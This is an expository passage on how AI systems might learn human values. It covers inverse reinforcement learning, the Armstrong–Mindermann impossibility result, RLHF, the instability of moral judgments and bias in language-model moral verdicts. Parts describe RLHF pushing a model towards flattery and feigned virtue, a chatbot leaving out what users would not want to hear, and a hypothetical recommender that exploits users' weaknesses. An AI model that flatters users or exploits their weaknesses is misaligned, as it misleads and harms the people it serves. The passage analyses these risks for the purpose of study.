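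Deciding which verdicts come from bias also takes judgment. Suppose the simple theory is utilitarianism, and the two contested verdicts are that the sheriff must not frame the innocent man and that the surgeon must not kill his patient. A utilitarian may suggest that the same aversion to using people lies behind both, which would reduce the ratio from 16 to 4. Psychologists could investigate whether that is so. The utilitarian may add that the aversion is a bias, which would reduce the ratio to 1. Her critic will say that it is how people recognise a real wrong. As with attempts to use evolution to discredit only some intuitions, the psychological facts do not settle who is right.

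A biased person can also reach the wrong conclusion with correct arithmetic. Suppose a rich man compares two theories, one on which people may keep whatever they legally own and one on which they must share it with the poor. Before considering any cases, he finds the first 20 times as plausible as the second. The pond and a quite different case then favour the second theory by 16 to 1, and he concludes, correctly given his prior, that the first is still slightly more probable. If he has made a mistake, it is in the figure of 20. He could check it by asking people who own very little what figure they would have started with, as Sidgwick's fourth condition would require.

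## Inferring values from imperfect human behaviour

Engineers face a problem like the rich man's in value learning, where a machine infers what people value from what they do or say. They attempt it because values are hard to write down. Even for scrambling an egg, nobody can easily specify everything that counts as success.

One common technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error how to collect the most reward. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application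 they know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Even perfectly rational behaviour leaves the reward uncertain. A driver who always takes the coast road may love the sea or hate the hills inland. Both explanations fit every trip so far, but they predict different choices if somebody builds a flat road inland. Rawat and Rust explain that observing people in sufficiently different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity.

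People also make mistakes, and researchers usually treat these as noise. They assume that a person is more likely to choose an action the more she values its results:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

If β is very large, she nearly always picks the best action, and if it is 0, she picks at random. This formula allows for random errors but not for bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A machine that treats all errors as random will infer that this person wants to smoke, because random errors would not go the same way every day.

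### Planners and rewards

The obvious remedy is to infer people's errors along with their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot support this inference. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and contains all her rationality, ignorance and bias. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward fit her if

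p(R) = π

The machine can observe only π. Every reward function fits some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces π regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any policy:

- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. On this interpretation she never makes a mistake.
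- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is always 0. She values nothing.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. Everything she does is a mistake.

These pairs are absurd descriptions of a human being, but more plausible pairs can also disagree. Suppose Ruth gives a stranger's suffering half the weight she gives a neighbour's. She can relieve 4 units of a neighbour's suffering, relieve 6 units of a stranger's, or help nobody. She helps the neighbour. A machine that serves her infers a reward function and then does whatever scores highest on it. The table gives three pairs that fit her behaviour, with the reward each assigns to her options.

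| Ruth's planner | Ruth's reward | Help neighbour | Help stranger | Help nobody | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | A stranger's relief counts half | 4 | 3 | 0 | Helps the neighbour |
| Halves the reward for helping strangers, then picks the highest | Everyone's relief counts equally | 4 | 6 | 0 | Helps the stranger |
| Picks the lowest reward | Relief is bad, and a stranger's is half as bad | −4 | −3 | 0 | Helps nobody |

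Watching Ruth for longer would not help, because all three pairs predict the same choice in every case of this kind. If she could relieve 10 units for a neighbour or 30 for a stranger, for example, all three predict that she would help the stranger. Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the point by assuming that the machine already has the person's whole policy. It can then predict everything she will do, so it learns nothing more by watching her.

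The first two rows repeat the disagreement between Butler and Godwin over whether partiality is part of a sound conscience or damage to it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", since the machine has to use what Ruth does to work out what she would count as doing well.

### Why simplicity does not help

Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories, might seem to exclude the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

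Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Ruth's behaviour has a million lines. No pair that fits her can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward reproduces her behaviour. But the pair on which she values nothing is only a few lines longer than that program, since its planner runs the program and its reward is always 0. The other two absurd pairs are almost as short. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot exclude any of the three.

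Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair would be longer, because it has to record where Ruth's behaviour departs from her values and by how much. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's values would have to specify how strong this effect is for that person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is plausible, but they offer this part only as a conjecture. Their proof also assumes a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little space.

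Even if a sensible pair of planner and reward turned out to be short, simplicity could not distinguish it from the pair with both reversed. Reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The third row of the table is the first row reversed in this way. Simplicity also doesn't help much in choosing between the first two rows, because either the reward or the planner has to contain the instruction to halve a stranger's relief.

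### How badly the machine could do

Choosing the wrong pair can lead to what decision theorists call regret, the difference between the reward the machine could have obtained and the reward it did obtain. When the machine helps the neighbour, its regret is 0 if the first row is correct, 2 if the second is and 4 if the third is, so its greatest possible regret is 4. The greatest possible regret is 3 if it helps the stranger and 6 if it helps nobody. Helping the stranger is therefore the most cautious choice, but it still risks half the worst regret in the table.

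Armstrong and Mindermann take a general version of this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. For any policy a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum regret possible for any policy on any reward function. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so observing the person cannot rule out that reward function.

The result concerns the worst case and does not show that a machine will probably do harm. Nobody seriously believes that Ruth is trying to increase suffering and always failing. If the machine's designers assume that people usually pursue what they value, they can discard the third row and the pair on which Ruth values nothing. That assumption is reasonable, but they did not infer it from her behaviour. It also leaves the first two rows, which are the ones people disagree about.

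In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a hand that loses only if he has four tens. She may want money and think four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confident manner that he has them. An observer could tell which from her reasoning if they knew what each step of it represents. A similar study of Ruth might show that she notices the stranger's suffering in full and then discounts it, but it would not show whether the discount is a mistake or one of her values.

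### Building in a model of bias

Evans and colleagues avoid the theorem by assuming a lot about how people go wrong. They model a range of possible agents who differ in their values, their beliefs, how noisy their choices are and how strongly immediate rewards attract them. Their program then uses Bayes' theorem to work out which of these agents would probably have behaved as the observed person did.

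The pull of immediate rewards follows a standard formula, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the thirtieth day comes, she will change her mind and prefer the $100.

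In one test, a simulated diner ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, she took a longer route that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A method that assumed her choices were consistent inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because the detour suggested that she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought she preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this could easily be an even split.

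The program treats the diner's values as what she would want if delay made no difference. One could object that she simply wants doughnuts when she is near them and salad when she is not. Most people would probably accept the program's answer, at least about smoking, but they would be relying on their own view of which desires count. Evans and colleagues also used human judgment as the standard for their program, and they list finding an alternative as a priority for future work.

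This kind of joint inference cannot settle Ruth's case. The first two rows of the table assign the same probability as each other to every choice she makes, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many choices the program observes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies joint inference to the choices of AI systems and finds that preference and error can trade off as explanations. Its method carries this uncertainty into the final estimate of preferences. That is safer than committing to a single account of the errors, but a machine serving Ruth would still have to decide whom to help.

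### When errors are informative

Bias does not always make a person's values harder to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that a machine with a correct model of the bias could often learn more about their values than about those of perfectly rational people. In one simulation, drivers differed in how much they cared about speed. Those who planned far ahead merged into the same gap in traffic however much they cared about it, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their values. Short-sighted drivers merged if they cared little about speed and tried to overtake if they cared a lot.

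With four possible reward functions, a random guess would give the true one a probability of 0.25. The logarithmic scores that Chan and colleagues report convert to a typical probability for the true reward that was still about 0.25 after the machine observed the far-sighted drivers, but about 0.5 after it observed the most short-sighted ones. The inverted judge in the earlier table was informative for a similar reason, but only to someone who knew about the inversion.

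A wrong model of the bias could be worse than no inference at all. In another simulation, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because she could not see a larger one further away. A machine that assumed she was rational apart from random errors concluded that the near reward was almost as good as the far one. Across many such cases, this assumption sometimes made the machine's estimates less accurate than they were before it observed anything. Chan and colleagues also found that the estimates were often much better when the machine modelled the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

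The researchers used simulations partly because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. If experimenters misunderstood which biases affected their subjects, they could misjudge the subjects' values and never find out. The same lack of an independent check appears in the argument about corrupted judgment. In a simulation, the researchers choose the reward function themselves, so they know the right answer.

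### What happens when the model is wrong

The damage from a wrong model depends on what it gets wrong. Misjudging only how noisy a person's choices are does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, within limits, this mistake only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. A machine might conclude that Ruth gives neighbours a weight of 2 and strangers a weight of 1, when the true weights are 1 and 0.5, but it would make the same choices for her.

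Errors about bias can be much more serious. Joey Hong and colleagues (2023), whose result is reviewed in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), proved that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. This is compatible with the encouraging finding by Chan and colleagues that a roughly correct model was often good enough in the cases they simulated, because Hong and colleagues proved only that such large errors are possible.

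Schwarzer and colleagues avoid specifying a model of behaviour by training a system to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples that pair behaviour with the reward it was meant to achieve. The system performed almost as well as possible on an existing test with suboptimal behaviour. The method requires new behaviour to be of the same kind as the training examples, and the true rewards in those examples must be known. A researcher can know the true reward after telling someone to move a block to a particular spot. For moral values, somebody would first have to decide whether Ruth's choices should be labelled "everyone counts equally" or "neighbours count double".

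People's false beliefs can be as hard to detect as their biases. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers people who learn by trying options and seeing which succeed. Suppose a donor tries two charities, which succeed 80 and 60 per cent of the time, but he overlooks half of all successes. He will choose between them exactly as an unbiased donor would if they succeeded 40 and 30 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only his choices, and does not know how often the charities succeed, can never tell whether he is biased.

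Experiments can sometimes reveal more. Biechy and colleagues also studied a form of confirmation bias in which the more confident people are, the more often they ignore disappointing results. If an observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives it up, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to tell the two apart reliably. The researchers say this would be far too disruptive for real people, and that fabricating outcomes should be forbidden. The test can also fail for a fixed bias like the donor's.

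Ruth may favour her neighbours because she believes that half of all help sent to strangers goes astray. A gentler experiment that might help is to show her that it arrives. If she then treats strangers and neighbours alike, her earlier choices reflected a mistake about the facts. If she still favours her neighbours, the machine is left with the first two rows. A slow change would be harder to interpret, because she might be correcting an error or acquiring a new value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer preferences from people who are still learning, and points out that earlier work on modelling human error assumed that people's way of behaving stays fixed.

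### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the beliefs about values and rationality that a machine needs but cannot get from observation. At a minimum, its designers have to assume that people tend to pursue what they value, and to say which departures from this count as errors. The first assumption is uncontroversial. Identifying errors is fairly easy for Google Maps, since few drivers want to get lost, but it is hard in Ruth's case.

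One source of normative assumptions is the way people constantly judge what others want and when others are being foolish. These judgments often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. There are too many such assumptions to write out by hand, so Gorman and Armstrong think a machine would need to learn many of them from examples that people have labelled. They add that programmers may put assumptions in without noticing when they correct what look like obvious errors.

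However, people agree less about rationality than this suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which gambles it was rational to choose, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Where people do agree, they may share a bias towards their own group. They might then all treat Ruth's partiality as a value, and a machine that learned from them would too.

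A second source is what a person wants her values to be. Gorman and Armstrong call these wishes meta-preferences, and their examples include wanting to be rid of one's unconscious prejudices. If Ruth wishes she cared about strangers as much as neighbours, that is a good reason to prefer the second row. But the wish may be as distorted as the behaviour it is meant to correct. The machine also has to infer the wish from something she says or does, which raises the separate problem of learning from stated verdicts.

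A machine that learns how people err can also exploit their errors. Gorman and Armstrong imagine a system that recommends one video a day, which users are more likely to finish if it suits their preferences or if its tricks exploit their weaknesses. When the system had information about both and was designed only to get videos finished, users finished about 77 per cent of them but were left worse off than if they had done something else. When a system with the same information chose whatever users would prefer, they finished only about 46 per cent but were left better off. The figures come from an invented model, but they illustrate why a machine's objective matters before it learns people's weaknesses.

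A good model of error could correct for weakness of will, but not for bad values that someone sincerely holds. Patrick Henry kept slaves while admitting that he could not justify it. A machine that assumed he was rational would infer that he valued convenience more than other people's freedom. One with a model of temptation might treat him like the smoker and infer that he valued their freedom but kept giving in. Hammond, who also kept slaves, praised slavery in Congress, so if he was sincere, he acted on what he valued. A machine that served him and inferred his values accurately would have a reason to defend slavery.

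## Training AI systems on human moral judgments

A machine can also learn from what people say is right. This would help with Patrick Henry, whose stated judgment of slavery was better than his conduct, but not with Hammond, whose judgment was as bad as his conduct. Developers now train AI systems on enormous numbers of stated judgments, so a mistake that many people make can reach everyone who uses the systems.

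### Labels, ratings and written principles

Most of this training concerns language models, which learn to predict text from a vast collection of human writing. Developers then use human judgments to adjust how the models answer.

Delphi, an early system released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2021, learned to judge everyday acts from about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments called the Commonsense Norm Bank. As Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) note in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, its makers presented the Norm Bank as a record of what participants thought rather than a standard of right and wrong. Users of the public version soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make Delphi approve of a terrible act it otherwise condemned.

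A more common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a second program, the reward model, learns scores that predict their choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can answer a question with flattery or with candour, and that 55 per cent of raters prefer the flattery. The flattering answer's score is then higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. A model that simply maximised its score would flatter every time. To prevent this, developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its earlier answers. If the penalty has weight β, the best it can do is

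odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp(0.2 / β)

If β is 0.1, a slight preference for flattery among the raters raises the share of the model's answers that flatter from half to about 88 per cent.

Developers also write principles and have a model criticise or rate answers by them. Anthropic calls its principles for its Claude models a constitution. In the January 2026 version, the company acknowledged that it might be wrong about ethics. It did not want Claude's ethics to be limited by the company's flaws or by those of Claude's time and place, and it asked Claude to treat moral questions as open. But it also told Claude to respect norms that most people accept, such as opposition to murder and torture, and to take a serious conflict with them as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. This is good protection against clever bad arguments, but in a society whose free members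 accepted slavery, the same advice might have steered a model away from the case for abolition.

### Judgments that change from day to day

Researchers who collect moral judgments for AI usually ask each person each question once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether once is enough by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

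Three of the repeated pairs in the second study were easy, and nearly everybody gave the same answer to them every time. The other three were hard. In one of these, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependants and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had one elderly dependant and had waited seven years, but would be able to work longer hours. People chose the first patient 63 per cent of the time.

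On the hard pairs, people departed from their own usual choice 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues report averages and spreads from which one can estimate that a person answering the same hard question twice would give conflicting answers about a fifth of the time.

Most of the instability in people's answers looks like noise in close decisions, because their answers were less stable when the facts they cared about nearly balanced. Carelessness does not seem to be the cause, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice.

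The researchers also trained a separate program on each session to predict that person's choices. In the second study, the predictions of programs trained on two sessions with the same person matched about 80 per cent of the time. But when the researchers simulated people who followed one rule perfectly, the predictions matched only 89 per cent of the time. More than half of the mismatch would therefore have arisen even if the participants had been perfectly consistent, because 60 answers are too few to learn someone's priorities exactly.

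Developers can reduce noise in moral judgments by asking a person the same question several times and using the majority answer. If each answer independently matches her usual choice 86 per cent of the time, the majority of three answers matches it about 95 per cent of the time. But her usual choice may be wrong. She may also have changed her mind for a good reason, in which case her earlier answers should not count as much as her later ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses this problem for AI systems that learn from unstable feedback.

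### Separating wording from moral stance

Training may also magnify biases or add new ones. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with people in the United States. Their first experiment used 22 dilemmas and 285 participants. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they leaned more strongly towards doing nothing when breaking a moral rule would do more good.

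A second experiment, with 474 participants, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model might answer "no" when asked whether a doctor should act, and "no" again when asked whether she should refrain. People did not show this tendency, so it probably did not come from human judgments. Cheung and her colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced the biases to that training.

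A model's lean towards "no" may not reveal anything about its moral views. When a model answers "yes", it affirms a claim, but it also uses a particular word and picks the option in a particular position. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied these three factors separately in 1.35 million trials, using 20 dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

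Huang's basic calculation is simple. Let p₁ be the probability that a model endorses an act when endorsing it means saying "yes", and p₂ the probability when endorsing it means saying "no". Then

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

bias = p₁ − p₂

Stance and bias both run from −1 to 1. If p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.3, the stance is only 0.2 and the bias is 0.6. Anyone who asked only the first question would think the model strongly favoured the act.

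Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91, close to the largest possible. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 and the position of the options for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, Luna had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the statement in the question, which a developer using only the simpler test would have missed.

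Letting the models reason first reduced some of these effects but not all of them. A better method was to let a model state its decision in its own words and have another model classify it. Two classifiers from different model families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers they both scored, and the stances they found had a typical correlation of 0.87 with those from numerical ratings. This gives researchers a good way to find out which act a model favours, but not whether the model is right. Someone who asks a chatbot a yes-or-no question will still get an answer that depends on the wording.

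### Filtering intuitions before training

Researchers could try to improve human judgments before a machine learns from them. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) propose a hybrid method that combines the public's judgments with expert scrutiny. They reserve the word "intuition" for moral judgments that come automatically and with confidence. They favour intuitions over personal preferences because they think moral judgment inclines people towards cooperation.

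Researchers would first collect intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias. They might draw participants' attention to framing, tell them that a question is disputed, or weaken racial stereotypes by showing pictures of admired African Americans. Philosophers and psychologists would then look for reasons that support the intuitions. Some conflicts would remain after both steps. With self-driving vehicles, for example, some people favour a public system that is cleaner and open to everyone, while others value the freedom of owning a car. Cecchini and colleagues would leave such conflicts to politics.

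The method should reduce noise, since confident judgments tend to be more stable than hesitant ones. But it may not help much with close calls like the hard kidney cases, where people are less likely to be confident and a machine most needs guidance.

The proposal can reduce only biases that researchers recognise and know how to correct. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that asking philosophers to consider other descriptions of a case did not weaken framing effects, so drawing attention to framing may achieve less than the proposal assumes. Cooperation does not guarantee good judgment either, since the ancient German raiders presumably cooperated well when they plundered their neighbours.

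Cecchini and colleagues answer the objection "garbage in, garbage out" with these debiasing techniques. They admit that deciding what counts as a bias requires moral assumptions, and they take theirs from the norms of liberal democracy and scientific practice. That is reasonable if those norms are sound. But planters in South Carolina in 1836 could have followed the same procedure with the accepted norms of their state, and might have classed sympathy for slaves as a bias.

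The method does nothing for insensitive judgments, because selecting the most confident ones adds no evidence.

### Coherent verdicts without human labels

Alizadeh and colleagues tried to do without human labels. They applied a search procedure called Internal Coherence Maximization to four openly available models trained only to predict text. The procedure first labels a few moral claims true or false at random, then adds and changes labels to raise a score. The score increases when the model can predict each label from the others and falls when labels contradict one another.

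For every model, the resulting labels matched the human ones on at least 81 per cent of a sample of 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank. The researchers also used ETHICS, a set of moral questions mostly written and labelled by crowdworkers. One small model's agreement with the human labels rose from 65 to 86 per cent on the everyday questions in ETHICS, but only from 52 to 60 per cent on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant.

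Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models already had a latent capacity for moral reasoning. The results show that the models had learned a great deal about what people call right and wrong. But the test counts a model's answer as wrong whenever it differs from the human labels, even if the labels are mistaken, so no score could show that a model judges better than the people who labelled the questions. The ETHICS dataset also excludes ambiguous cases, so a high score on it is little evidence of how well a model judges disputed ones.

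Coherence does not show that a set of judgments is correct either, as critics of reflective equilibrium have argued. For a model trained only on pro-slavery newspapers from 1836, the most coherent labels might be ones that approve of slavery. The procedure removes noise from individual raters, but the model learned to predict labels from human writing, so it can keep any bias that most of the writers shared.

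Another test in the same paper, which depends less on crowdworkers' opinions, checks whether models affirm rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for 213 groups of people. The failure rate was 12 per cent for the original models, nearly 10 per cent for their chatbot versions and about 4 per cent for the coherent labels. The lower rate may reflect a real reduction in prejudice, but one version of the test uses statements about the world as it is, for instance that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country. A model that calls this false fails the item, even though it may be describing North Korean law correctly. All the models did better on statements about the rights people should have.

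### Judging reasons instead of verdicts

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, objects to scoring models against human answers at all. They think reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so there is usually no agreed truth to score against. Of the 69 papers they reviewed on the moral competence of language models, 52 compared verdicts with some reference standard, and only 10 tested whether a verdict fell within an acceptable range. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar would test whether a model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, supports its verdicts with good reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes.

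Checking whether a model treats similar cases alike would expose noise and framing effects. Asking the model for its reasons could also expose some biases. If a model answers that a landlord may evict a tenant because contracts are binding, a tester can ask about a landlord who has broken the contract himself. If the model's answer excuses the breach, it contradicts the reason given for the eviction.

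A model may also state a reason that played no part in its verdict, and Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that checked for this. They also point out that nearly all the tests use short stories in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. People often go wrong earlier, by failing to notice such facts, as when an envious man never notices anything good about his rival. A model could reason well about every test story and still overlook the same things in practice.

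The proposal also needs a standard for what is clearly unreasonable. In 1836, the year of Hammond's speech, the House of Representatives resolved to set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them. A test based on what most congressmen then thought reasonable might have accepted Hammond's view and rejected the petitioners'. A model could also give good-sounding reasons for its verdicts and apply those reasons consistently even if the verdicts had nothing to do with moral truth.

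### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI should then act where these extrapolated wishes agree, rather than simply do what people want now. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box B serves the wish behind his request.

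This is a good remedy for mistakes about facts. If Ruth favours her neighbours only because of a false belief about aid to strangers, a better-informed Ruth would want to help strangers more. Thinking longer would probably also remove much of the noise from her judgments. Yudkowsky also wanted to leave room for moral growth, so that an AI would not make one generation's values permanent.

Bias is harder to remove, because people rely on their present values when they reflect. Reflection can magnify inaccuracy as well as accuracy, as the earlier calculation with three judgments showed. Becoming more like the person one wishes to be does not help if the wish is bad, and Hammond, for example, may have wished to be a firmer master.

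The result of extrapolating people's moral judgments may also depend on the order in which they learn things, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings about philosophers suggest. An AI could extrapolate from many orders and look for agreement, but this would not remove a bias present in all of them.

If people's values are insensitive to moral truth, Yudkowsky's procedure may produce well-informed agreement without bringing anyone closer to that truth. A realist should worry about this more than an antirealist such as Street. On either view, the AI needs information about people's present values before it can extrapolate from them, and those values cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

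### Evolutionary debunking and AI values

An AI that works out what people would think if they knew more will have to consider how evolution shaped their values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what debunking arguments imply for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. If the most sweeping arguments succeed, nobody can make even a reasonable guess about which values are appropriate. Dale and Saad argue that developers can't avoid this problem by telling an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment and the same argument applies to it.

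Narrower arguments could also change what developers should aim at. Suppose they decide to combine everyone's preferences except those of conscious machines, if any exist. If people favour this exclusion only because their ancestors benefited from cooperating with other humans, developers have a reason to distrust it. They would need to settle whether the exclusion is justified before combining any preferences, because they cannot learn from the result whose preferences should have been included.

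Dale and Saad also worry that an AI with good values might lose them when it encounters a debunking argument after training. Hiding the arguments would probably fail, because a capable system could reconstruct them from what it knows about biology and reasoning. Teaching it to accept a few good ones is also risky, because an AI that learns to reject favouritism towards humans might go on to reject people's special concern for their friends and family. Dale and Saad suggest that rejecting this concern could be a mistake. Butler would agree, but Godwin would probably consider it an improvement.

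They recommend that an AI err on the side of changing its values too little. A powerful system that adopts terrible values could do irreversible harm, whereas people may be able to correct an existing error that it keeps. This is sensible, but it relies on human overseers to recognise the error, and they may share it.

Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. As a test, developers might give a utilitarian system, a deontological system and one that defends common-sense morality fabricated evidence that evolution alone explains why people think premature death is bad. The three systems would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. If the parliament requires unanimity, a single vote against would block the killing.

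This gives more protection if the members make mistakes independently. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly voting to kill, the chance that all three independently do so is 0.1 per cent. If a single flaw misleads all three whenever it misleads one, the chance remains 10 per cent. In Dale and Saad's illustration, the three members are copies of the same model trained to take different positions, so they could easily share a flaw.

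Requiring unanimity also makes it harder to correct existing errors. If each of the three members has a 70 per cent chance of recognising a needed moral reform, and they judge independently, all three will support it only about a third of the time. Dale and Saad accept that their approach suits only situations where it is usually safer to do nothing for a while.

### Whether sinful minds can supply the lessons

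In *AI and the doctrine of sin*, an article for *The Melbourne Anglican*, Driscoll (2025) argues that sin affects every stage of training. Language models learn from the internet, which he thinks fits Paul's list of "the works of the flesh" in Galatians, including jealousy, anger and division. Training a model on paid raters' judgments of its answers teaches it to please the raters and to simulate virtue when convenient. He says written principles do not solve the problem because they "too originate from sinful minds".

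Driscoll supports the point about pleasing people by describing how he asked a chatbot to summarize an evangelistic talk about sin and the cross. The summary mentioned neither, and he infers that the chatbot left out what users would not want to hear. He may be right, but one bad summary could have other causes, and he does not report trying talks on other subjects. The earlier calculation about flattery is a stronger reason to take his worry seriously.

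Driscoll's objection to written principles proves less. A rule can come from a sinful mind and still be good, as "do not murder" would be even if a murderer wrote it. The rule's origin is a reason to check it, and whether anyone can check it depends on how much sin has damaged human judgment. If the damage were total, Driscoll could not trust his own judgment that early chatbots were racist and abusive. He does not seem to think it is total, since he says that humanity's collective output reflects "both brilliance and depravity".

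Aquinas, and Calvin in his milder passages, would expect a machine to learn something worthwhile from that output, because on their view most of what people have written about murder, theft and false witness should be roughly right. The written record also includes people who recognized the errors of their own society, so a model can learn from Douglass and the Germantown settlers as well as from Hammond. But a model does not learn which of them to believe just from being trained this way, and for much of history people who defended slavery probably had more chance to publish than slaves did.

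Developers can work around partial corruption in human judgment more easily when they know where to expect it. A man who asks a chatbot whether he cheated his sister over an inheritance will probably give a higher rating to an answer that clears him. A stranger rating the same answer has no stake in it, so developers can reduce the influence of self-interest by having people rate advice about other people's quarrels. But if the stranger believes that sons deserve more than daughters, his rating will still train the chatbot to favor the brother.
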